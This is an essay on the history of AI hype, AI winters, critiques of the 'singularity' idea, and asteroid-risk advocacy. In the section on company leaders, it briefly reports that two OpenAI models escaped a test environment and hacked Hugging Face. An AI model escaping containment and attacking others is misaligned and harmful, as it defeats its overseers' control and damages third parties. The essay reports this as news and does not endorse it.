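The perceptron's light sensors fed a layer of intermediate units. The machine multiplied each unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and gave one answer if the total reached a threshold and another otherwise. Training changed the weights after mistakes. If some setting of the weights would sort the images correctly, this procedure was certain to find one eventually, but for many tasks no such setting exists. The 1958 version judged images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could tell left from right but could not have told triangles from squares of the same size scattered at random.

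Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a researcher teaching a room-sized machine to distinguish men from women, and correcting it when it mistook George Harrison's haircut for a woman's. The whole machine imitated a single neuron, and the public eventually realised that the "electronic brain" was less powerful than a mouse's brain.

Rosenblatt's main critics worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, analysed the limits of machines like Rosenblatt's in their book *Perceptrons*, and funding for neural networks shrank. Pilling and Coulton (2019), in *Forget the Singularity, its mundane artificial intelligence*, wrote that the book drew money away from AI and brought on its first winter. But much of the money stayed within AI and went to symbolic research. The sociologist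 Mikel Olazaran argued that the official story, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an established field. Researchers rewrote that story when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Sceptics were right about the 1958 machine, but those who dismissed the whole approach were wrong, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

### Shakey in *Life* magazine

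Between 1966 and 1972, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that had switched from building neural networks to symbolic AI built a robot called Shakey. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a camera on top, that could plan a route and push boxes. Darrach (1970) introduced it to the readers of *Life* in *Shaky, the first electronic person*. He had watched it push a ramp against a platform, roll up the ramp and knock a block off the platform. He wrote that, with the right devices, it could travel about the Moon for months without a signal from Earth.

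Darrach's article is best known for a prediction he attributed to Minsky, that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers. Minsky denied having said this. Darrach reported that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic, but that they all expected such a machine.

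The article later gives a fair account of Good's intelligence explosion, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought possible. They also worried about control, and explained why it would be difficult to switch off a machine that ran a country's economy. *Life* therefore gave its readers the serious argument and an inflated description of a robot in the same article, which makes it hard to treat the sensational and sober versions as competing accounts.

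Shakey's builders recalled in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that the robot actually worked in half a dozen rooms of large painted blocks. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum guessed that it never covered a kilometre in total. Darrach described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, which would cover a kilometre in less than ten minutes. He also got the mathematician Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

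The project ended in 1972 without meeting its original aims. According to Feigenbaum, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had lost interest in robots and moved its support to speech understanding and programs built on expert knowledge, and SRI went on to work on both. None of the builders blamed *Life* for the project's end. Charles Rosen, who had led the project, said the article contained "a lot of rubbish" but had won them a lot of notoriety, and SRI's *Shakey the Robot* still repeats the magazine's phrase "first electronic person". Most route-finding in digital maps now uses some variant of A*, a method Shakey's builders invented for finding the shortest path.

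### The Lighthill report

As applications for AI research grew, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill approved of advanced automation and of using computers to study the nervous system, but he saw little case for the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots".

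His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine facts or choices grows so fast that quicker computers hardly help. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

Lighthill also suggested that robots were a popular research topic partly because they had gripped people's imagination, from *Frankenstein* to modern science fiction. He asked how far scientists should feel bound to satisfy the public's taste for robots. This comes close to trivialising the work, but he called the arguments for building robots serious and spent pages on the results.

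Lighthill gave a better reason for doubting the grandest forecasts. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it was wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out. That is a sound way to treat forecasts from a field that has missed its dates before, though its record is better evidence about when such a machine might arrive than about whether it is possible. Lighthill was also too pessimistic in places. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but in the late 1980s Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten ZIP codes.

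John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had overlooked the field's central aim, to study problem-solving itself, whether in brains or machines. But he also admitted that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that proved mistaken, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

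An overview attached to the symposium describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Historians doubt that Lighthill's arguments caused all of it. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. It also quoted an earlier historian, James Fleck, who thought that AI researchers at Edinburgh had annoyed other departments by attracting too much publicity and doing too little teaching. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) leaves open how much this steering influenced Lighthill.

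The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. He argues that the council wanted a justification for ending its support of Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, and that there was no general collapse in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for the field, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the five worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The association as a whole had grown by less than half since 1969.

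Membership measures interest, and a field can gain members while its largest laboratories lose grants. Haigh accepts that elite laboratories may have suffered, but suspects that their researchers later presented their own troubles as the whole field's. He also offers a cause for those troubles other than disappointment. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use.

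### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Feigenbaum, their leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. According to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC computers into detailed lists for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week.

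Governments joined the boom. Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that people could talk to, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that they would lose the industry without massive public investment. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military uses, including self-driving vehicles. Some of the press was sceptical. A reviewer of Feigenbaum's book on the Japanese project, writing in The New York Review of Books, thought the project's chances of full success were "very dim" if words like "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

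Researchers saw the danger too. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would close, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but said some colleagues already called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

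Much of it happened. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance computing. Companies that had bought expert systems to reduce their spending on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few firms could afford a team that size.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as disputed ideas and reached the market through start-ups with university connections, but they became standard, sold by firms such as Oracle. The comparison suggests that bold promises alone do not produce a winter. Buyers abandoned expert systems because they cost too much to keep running.

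The slump was long. In Google's collection of English-language texts, the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. But the slump was not worldwide, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Avoiding the name

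McDermott had also predicted that researchers would rename their projects. The journalist John Markoff wrote in 2005 that people had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Pilling and Coulton, who quote him, add that the work continued under names such as "informatics" and "pattern recognition". They apply his remark to the winter of the 1970s, although he was writing about thirty years later, after the larger slump.

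This is the best evidence in AI's history that hype damaged a name, but it has gaps. Markoff did not count how many researchers avoided the term. Haigh explains part of the change differently, saying that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean symbolic AI, so people who worked on neural networks called their field machine learning. They may have avoided the label more because it was inaccurate than because it was embarrassing. Universities also kept using the term. A 1991 model curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover.

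The habit is also older than the winters. Shakey's builders first called it an "automaton", and one of them, Peter Hart, thought this was perhaps because "robot" sounded like science fiction. In the 1980s, promoters often sold expert systems as a less controversial alternative to AI. In each case researchers changed the words and continued the work, so their embarrassment did not mean they had decided machine intelligence was impossible.

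### Who made the promises

Most of the inflated promises came from researchers. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". According to an extract from Melanie Mitchell's history of the field, published by Macmillan, McCarthy founded his Stanford project to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Journalists added talk of monsters and trips to the Moon, and spread the claims to people who would not have read a technical paper. Minsky's disputed quotation is the only case in which it is unclear whether the researcher or the reporter was responsible.

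Haigh explains that early AI researchers promised so much because they needed expensive computers, had few products to sell and depended on a handful of sponsors, whom they had to persuade that spectacular success was close. This dependence also explains why losing one sponsor could do so much damage. Brown explains hype in other sciences in the same way.

Historians disagree about why sponsors left, and the answer probably differs from case to case. The explanation that researchers had failed to deliver what they promised fits the late 1980s best, although Haigh adds that budget cuts under President Reagan contributed. In the 1970s, the American law and the British council's quarrel with Edinburgh were at least as important. Mathematicians had also shown that many of AI's central problems belonged to a class for which nobody knew a reliably fast method, so a funder could have withdrawn for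 technical reasons rather than in reaction to hype.

A winter can also help a field. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the loss of faith in dominant methods made room for new ones.

### GPT-5, the "hype correction" and the bubble

OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Users soon posted examples of its mistakes on simple tasks such as labelling maps. So many users missed the previous model that OpenAI brought it back. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI would not get much better. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong.

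Sacks's remark is a clear example of dismissing the intelligence explosion during a disappointment. His reason was that competing models were performing about equally well and none was improving much faster than the rest. That was a fair objection to forecasts that one company would suddenly take the lead, but weak evidence that progress had stopped. In September, GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model together solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

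Will Douglas Heaven's article *The great AI hype correction of 2025*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025, cited among other evidence a study in which 95% of businesses that had tried AI had gained no measurable value from it. Businesses can fail to gain value from AI even while the models improve rapidly. Ten months later, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been unsolved since 1991.

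The bubble warnings of 2026 were mostly about money. In November the Bank of England said that borrowing to pay for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system, and that share prices depended on AI earning the profits investors expected, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Neither point implies that the systems do not work. In August 2025 Altman had told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that it was still the most important development in a very long time. He had an interest in the second claim, but the two are consistent. A company can build a very capable model and still lose money if it pays too much for its data centres or if competitors sell something similar for less.

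In the 1980s, doubts about the technology and doubts about the investment went together, because expert systems disappointed both their users and their investors. By late 2026 the two had separated, with lenders growing more nervous while the models solved harder problems. A financial collapse could still slow progress, even if nobody had found a flaw in the case for superintelligence, because training larger models requires enormous spending on computers.

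## The word "singularity" from 1993 to 2026

AI researchers sometimes dropped the name "artificial intelligence" to protect their work. The word "singularity" caused similar trouble for people who studied superintelligence, and one of their main organisations dropped it in 2013. Yet by the summer of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were using it in public. Many people rejected the idea in the years between, and most of them gave reasons in print. Some were responding to Good's argument about machines that design better machines, and others to a different argument with the same name or only to a popular image.

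### Vinge's expectations and the symposium of 1998

Vinge expected the good press for the singularity's critics to be temporary. He thought the singularity would loom larger as it approached, until the notion became "a commonplace". When he began writing science fiction in the mid-1960s, unusual ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He also thought the idea had caused problems for science fiction writers first, because they try to describe in detail what technology will do and kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future".

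Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to organise a proper examination of the idea. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people had discussed it in thousands of conversations but rarely kept to one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people, including Minsky and Good, to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

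Hanson's own comment made two objections. The first concerned speed. He imagined an engineer working on the task of making itself 1% smarter. Suppose that this takes a week, and that the next 1% requires the same amount of work. The smarter engineer finishes it slightly sooner, and the total time for an unlimited number of improvements is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks

Suppose an AI takes a week to make itself 1% more intelligent, and its working speed rises in proportion to its intelligence. If every further 1% improvement requires the same amount of work, its intelligence would grow to infinity in less than two years. But if each improvement requires 1% more work than the last, each one still takes a week, and growth stays at 1% a week. Hanson expected the work to become harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making engineers more productive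 for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because they had also become harder to design.

Hanson's second objection was to the opaque wall. Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that people, who can, should be able to work out a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He thought the word "unknowable" stopped clever people from thinking further, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

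Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would probably appear within a century, but disputed particular steps in the reasoning. Trivialisation is supposed to prevent objections of this kind.

Some sympathisers were already worried about ridicule. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who preferred to call the event "the Spike", conceded that it sounded like religious prophecy and that its predicted dates were awkwardly close to the millennium. But he warned that if people put off analysing it because it seemed too frightening or "too silly", they would lose the chance to influence it. Another participant hoped it was not too late to rename the concept, and suggested "the transcendence".

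The symposium ended in frustration. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. In his ranking of possible outcomes, the second was that no singularity would happen because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes. The participants had been using one word for several ideas, and films did not cause that confusion. But the participants already found the subject interesting, so their seriousness is little evidence of how seriously other people took it.

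### Kurzweil's curves and "the rapture of the geeks"

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He based his case on accelerating change, the claim that computing power and other technologies improve exponentially. Good's argument was instead about a machine that improves its own design, which could happen while technology in general was advancing slowly and might not happen even after a century of acceleration.

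In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special report to the singularity. Its most hostile article, *Singular Simplicity* by the German philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2008), denied that progress was accelerating. Nordmann's grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years, whereas Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which he thought people should not confuse with technological progress.

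Nordmann also argued that even a real trend need not continue. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute directly from the brain to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this and expected such communication to match speech by 2020. They ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit, which made the method far more tedious than talking. He suggested that the idea was popular because specialists who collaborate across many fields have to take one another's claims on trust, so they have little reason to challenge an extravagant one.

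This is a real answer to Kurzweil, and it does not depend on any film, but it barely addresses Good's argument. Nordmann mentioned machines that perfect themselves near the beginning of the article and did not return to them. One reader complained in a comment that accelerating progress was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could build a self-improving AI.

The science journalist John Horgan was ruder. In 2010, *The New York Times* ran a long article about Kurzweil in its Sunday business section, and Horgan responded in *Scientific American* with *Singularity Schtick*. He described the movement as a cult and used the phrase "rapture of the geeks", a reference to the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or was repeating them to sell books and health supplements.

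Horgan also had an argument. Kurzweil had claimed that the brain is much simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that this complexity had made their work hard to use in medicine. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, patients had seen little benefit. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil, who hoped to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father. It has much less force against Good, because a machine that designs machines does not have to be a copy of a brain.

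Horgan complained that the press had been too respectful of the singularity. He thought the *Times* had implied that the idea deserved attention because accomplished people believed in it, and he answered that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too. His example supports the view that media inflate the idea, since at least in this case the newspaper lent it credibility and the ridicule came from a specialist in science.

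In March 2011, after Kurzweil appeared in *TIME* and on the satirical television programme *The Daily Show*, the blog Futurismic predicted that the attention would expose his supporters to mockery. Its author argued that journalists look for a leader and would treat Kurzweil as the spokesman for a movement that was really a collection of quarrelling factions. The author also doubted that one in ten people on a British street would recognise the word "singularity". That was a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone knew the idea well enough to dismiss it.

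Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* (2014) is a clearer case of dismissal by association. It was part of a series on myths about robots and how science fiction helps spread them. It suggested that powerful people might be ignoring the singularity "because they recognize it as science fiction", noted that a science fiction writer had proposed it, and called it "the rapture for nerds". This account of the idea's origin is incomplete, because Vinge's lecture quotes at length the argument of Good, who was a statistician.

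The same article also made proper arguments. It cited the failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky, and how little scientists knew about how people think. It also quoted Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, who observed that a program that beat the world chess champion could do nothing else, and that researchers were only building better specialised systems. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2014, although a single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems.

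The article observed that storytellers tend to skip the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In *The Terminator*, Skynet "got smart", and Vinge's own novella *True Names* explains the origin of its AI in a few paragraphs of the final scene. Readers who knew the idea only from such stories would reasonably conclude that its supporters had no account of how it could happen. But Good had one, and critics have to answer it to refute him.

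The religious comparison predated these attacks. Broderick had mentioned the Rapture in 1998 while asking people to take the subject seriously, and the novelist David Brin had placed Vinge in a long tradition of dreams of transcendence while calling a singularity highly likely. Whether someone makes the comparison is therefore poor evidence of whether they have considered the argument.

### Chalmers and 26 replies

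The philosopher David Chalmers thought that people had often discussed the idea outside universities and without much rigour. He gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and developed it into a long article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal then published 26 articles in response. In his answer to them, Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated his argument in three premises:

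1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above human level soon after.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will soon after be AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He allowed for "defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build more capable systems. He set out the argument this way to make sceptics name the premise they rejected.

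Chalmers counted about four articles that wholeheartedly accepted that a singularity was likely, and about eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, about seven were firmly sceptical, and one, on consciousness, did not fit the classification. Three of the firmly sceptical articles engaged with his arguments in detail, but he judged that the other four expressed doubts without really engaging with them.

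The four had reasons, and films were not among them, which weakens the complaint that critics do not examine the idea. Three suggested that human intelligence requires understanding, a body or a culture as well as information processing. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI those things too. The fourth, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that human-level AI was far off and that designing a greater intelligence would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers replied that his claim covered centuries, so a distant date was no objection to it. The longer timescale makes his argument easier to defend than Vinge's, and also less alarming.

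The best of the detailed objections came from Drew McDermott, who had described a possible "AI winter" in 1984. He pointed out that each generation of machines might improve on the last by a smaller amount, so that the series approaches a limit. If the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they never add up to more than 1. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least some fixed amount, so the total gain would eventually pass any limit.

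The reply is logically correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that engineers or machines will manage another step of that size. As Chalmers acknowledged, the dispute is then about whether they will. McDermott's worry is close to the one Hanson raised in 1998, and neither man had to misrepresent the hypothesis to raise it.

McDermott came closer to dismissal, arguing that people should worry about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, while thousands studied the internet and millions studied the environment.

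The count shows that by about 2010 a scholarly journal could gather philosophers, AI researchers and a physicist to argue about the subject under its most ridiculed name. It is not a survey of academic opinion, since Chalmers was judging his own critics and the contributors included Kurzweil and a researcher from the Singularity Institute. Chalmers also observed that very few of the science fiction works Broderick discussed in his contribution involve machines that design ever better machines. Most just feature a being cleverer than humans, so their readers would have had little chance to encounter the argument, let alone reject it.

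### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small non-profit that studied the risks of superhuman AI. In 2012 a staff member published an online post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The post describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether its people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, although the summary did not mention accelerating change. The post also mentions a friend in Britain who avoided the word because his acquaintances considered the Kurzweil version "a bit mental". A commenter reported that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name.

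This is the most direct evidence in the word's history that an association can stop an expert from examining an argument. It also changes the account of popular media's role, because the researcher attributed another futurist's serious but disputed theory to the institute, rather than associating it with films like *Terminator*. A successful book had made that theory famous, much as *Futurismic* had feared.

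The evidence is still only a few second-hand anecdotes from people who felt outsiders had misjudged them. One commenter asked whether the academic would have dismissed the institute anyway after reading more, since some of its premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. Another pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas.

The official reason for the change was a deal with Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found. In December 2012 it acquired the Singularity Summit from the institute, which agreed to take a new name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan".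 The new name also suited a move towards technical research and away from what MIRI called "movement-building".

Reputation therefore probably influenced the choice of the new name, but the institute needed one because of the sale. According to the 2012 post, a change within the next year was very unlikely. If embarrassment had been the only reason for the change, the institute might have kept the old name longer.

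### *Transcendence* and the warning of 2014

In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, Johnny Depp plays a researcher who becomes a rogue artificial intelligence. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek opened an article with a reference to the film and wrote that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines might be "our worst mistake in history".

The blogger Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduced a passage from an earlier version, in which the four scientists asked what people would do if an advanced alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet humanity was treating AI in roughly that way. They complained that little serious research on the dangers took place outside a few small institutes, and named four, including the newly renamed MIRI. Moss (2014) noted for Cambridge's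 philosophy faculty that three of the scientists, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, sat on the advisory board of another of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Some of the coverage turned the warning into a joke. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* took its headline from Apple's voice assistant, which the scientists had mentioned as an example of recent progress. It remarked that nobody could tell whether Hawking had enjoyed the film *Transcendence*. *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the trade magazine Electronic Design, reported the argument seriously, though its writer admitted to not having seen the film. *Transcendence* helped get the scientists coverage in both publications.

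Jaron Lanier, the former promoter of virtual reality, gave a more substantial reply in November. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the alarm that Hawking and Musk had raised. He thought people had attached a religious story, a version of the Frankenstein myth, to useful techniques such as face recognition. Believers promised too much, and the disappointment led to AI winters that wrecked careers. His main example was machine translation, which companies presented as the work of an artificial mind even though it depended on examples they took every day from millions of human translators without paying them.

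Lanier knew the technology well, having been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognition. His example is good evidence that the translation programs of 2014 were not independent minds, and it raises a fair question about pay. But Hawking and his colleagues were warning about machines that did not yet exist, and the faults of existing machines are weak evidence about future ones. Lanier also described the two men he was criticising as among the most respected figures in science and technology. He treated their fear as a mistaken position with influential backers rather than as a film plot.

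Academic discussion of the hypothesis grew in the same period, mostly under another name. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the journal *Futures*. The review's title suggests that readers still needed some persuading. In Hanson's symposium sixteen years before the book, Bostrom had separated superintelligence from the other meanings of "singularity" because he thought only that idea was worth defending, and he used it alone as his title.

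### Company leaders adopt the word

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought "singularity" back into the headlines with *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He conceded that people still died of disease and that robots were not yet walking the streets, and he found the situation much less weird than he would have expected. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that people argued fiercely about the claim on social media. Kahn thought that new research on AI systems that modify their own code supported it.

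In January 2026, Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity", just as his company xAI completed a $20 billion funding round (LaPresse, 2026). A month later, according to Ma (2026), he saw its beginning in a social network where AI agents talk to one another. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity".

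Altman went further in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quoted him recalling that he and his colleagues used to discuss the moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Even while they were trying to build superintelligence, they half treated it as a joke.

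These would be strange occasions for using the word if popular media had ruined it. Musk was raising money and Hassabis was presenting products, so each presumably expected the audience to find it exciting, or at least tolerable. Hassabis was not entirely confident, and told Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that Google had "debated it back and forth" before the speech. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

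Some journalists responded with mockery. The Verge expressed its incredulity in a headline, *Demis Hassabis said this might be the 'foothills of the singularity.' What?* (Bonifield, 2026). Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared Altman's pronouncements to a teenager's first science fiction novel, written with the help of cannabis and too much *Star Trek*. The comparison is almost pure trivialisation, but the writer also made the substantive complaint that Altman's essay presented AI as all benefit. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, criticised the same essay but took seriously the idea that superintelligence was approaching. He objected that Altman was reassuring people when the likely outcome was bad.

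Other sceptics argued from evidence. Electrek (2026), which covers electric cars, pointed out that Musk had forecast in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025, and had then moved the date to 2026. It suspected him of trying to distract investors from Tesla's falling sales. Musk's record is a good reason to discount his forecasts, but it has no bearing on other people's.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack was not evidence of a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

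Jackson and Altman were partly talking about different things. Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, whereas Altman describes a gradual change that begins while daily life still looks normal. Hassabis told Albergotti that he uses the word for "the era that we're in". Under such a definition, almost any new capability can count as confirmation that the singularity is happening. Good's process is easier to check. Axios reported in August 2026 that AI systems were beginning to automate research, but people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers, so the machines were not yet designing their successors on their own.

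## Asteroids, nanotechnology and films that moved officials

Sensational fiction is not enough on its own to make people dismiss an idea. Asteroid impacts, computer hacking and microscopic machines that copy themselves all became subjects of popular thrillers, with very different results. NASA now has a programme to defend the Earth against asteroids. A film about a teenage hacker prompted a question from a president and, a year later, a directive on computer security. The self-copying machines never got the large research programme that their inventor wanted.

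### Why people laughed at asteroids

An asteroid a mile wide would throw up enough dust to dim the sun for months and ruin harvests around the world. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman told Congress that such an impact could kill billions of people, and that one happens perhaps once every few hundred thousand years. Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, put an American's chance of dying in an impact at 1 in 20,000, about the same as in an airliner crash. The risk is that high because one impact would kill so many people. For example, if an impact every 350,000 years killed a quarter of humanity, the risk over a 70-year life would be

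70/350,000 × 1/4 = 1/20,000

Astronomers who made this case complained of the same "giggle factor" as the SETI researchers. According to Time, the scientists who began looking for dangerous asteroids in the 1970s had little money and drew giggles in Congress. Hollywood released a poor disaster film, *Meteor*, in 1979, but Don Yeomans, who later ran NASA's asteroid programme, gave a simpler explanation for the laughter. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), he recalled people asking, "Yeah, when was the last time?" They did not take the threat seriously because nobody had seen a large impact.

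Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, recalled that columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favourite target, when he expressed concern about impacts. In 1992 weapons scientists met at Los Alamos to discuss how to destroy an approaching asteroid, and many of them proposed technology from the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The organisers kept reporters out. Journalists suspected that the scientists wanted a new enemy to replace the Soviet Union. They had some reason to, because much of the work relied on an analysis that greatly exaggerated the danger from small asteroids, which burn up in the atmosphere.

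Scientists could be wary of the subject too. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on the extinction of the dinosaurs at first rejected a paper by Chapman and his colleague David Morrison on the modern danger from asteroids, fearing that it would distort a rational discussion of the past. Chapman and Morrison appealed and got space for a poster, but no talk.

Morrison then led a NASA committee that in 1992 proposed six new telescopes, at a cost of $50 million plus about $10 million a year. The telescopes would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide over 25 years. The committee named its plan the Spaceguard Survey, after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, so its members evidently did not think a link with science fiction would ruin their case. NASA gave the existing searches less than $500,000 in 1993. Chapman blamed this partly on the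 giggle factor and partly on a senior official, Wesley Huntress, who saw the searches as competition for the basic research he preferred.

### The comet and the two films

In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. They left black spots as large as the Earth, which anyone with a small telescope could see, and made headlines around the world for a week. Chapman believed the crash made the public see impacts as a real possibility rather than "a theoretical curiosity". A poll in early 1993 had found that only 25% of Americans had heard of the danger. Chapman gave no later figure, so the size of the change is uncertain.

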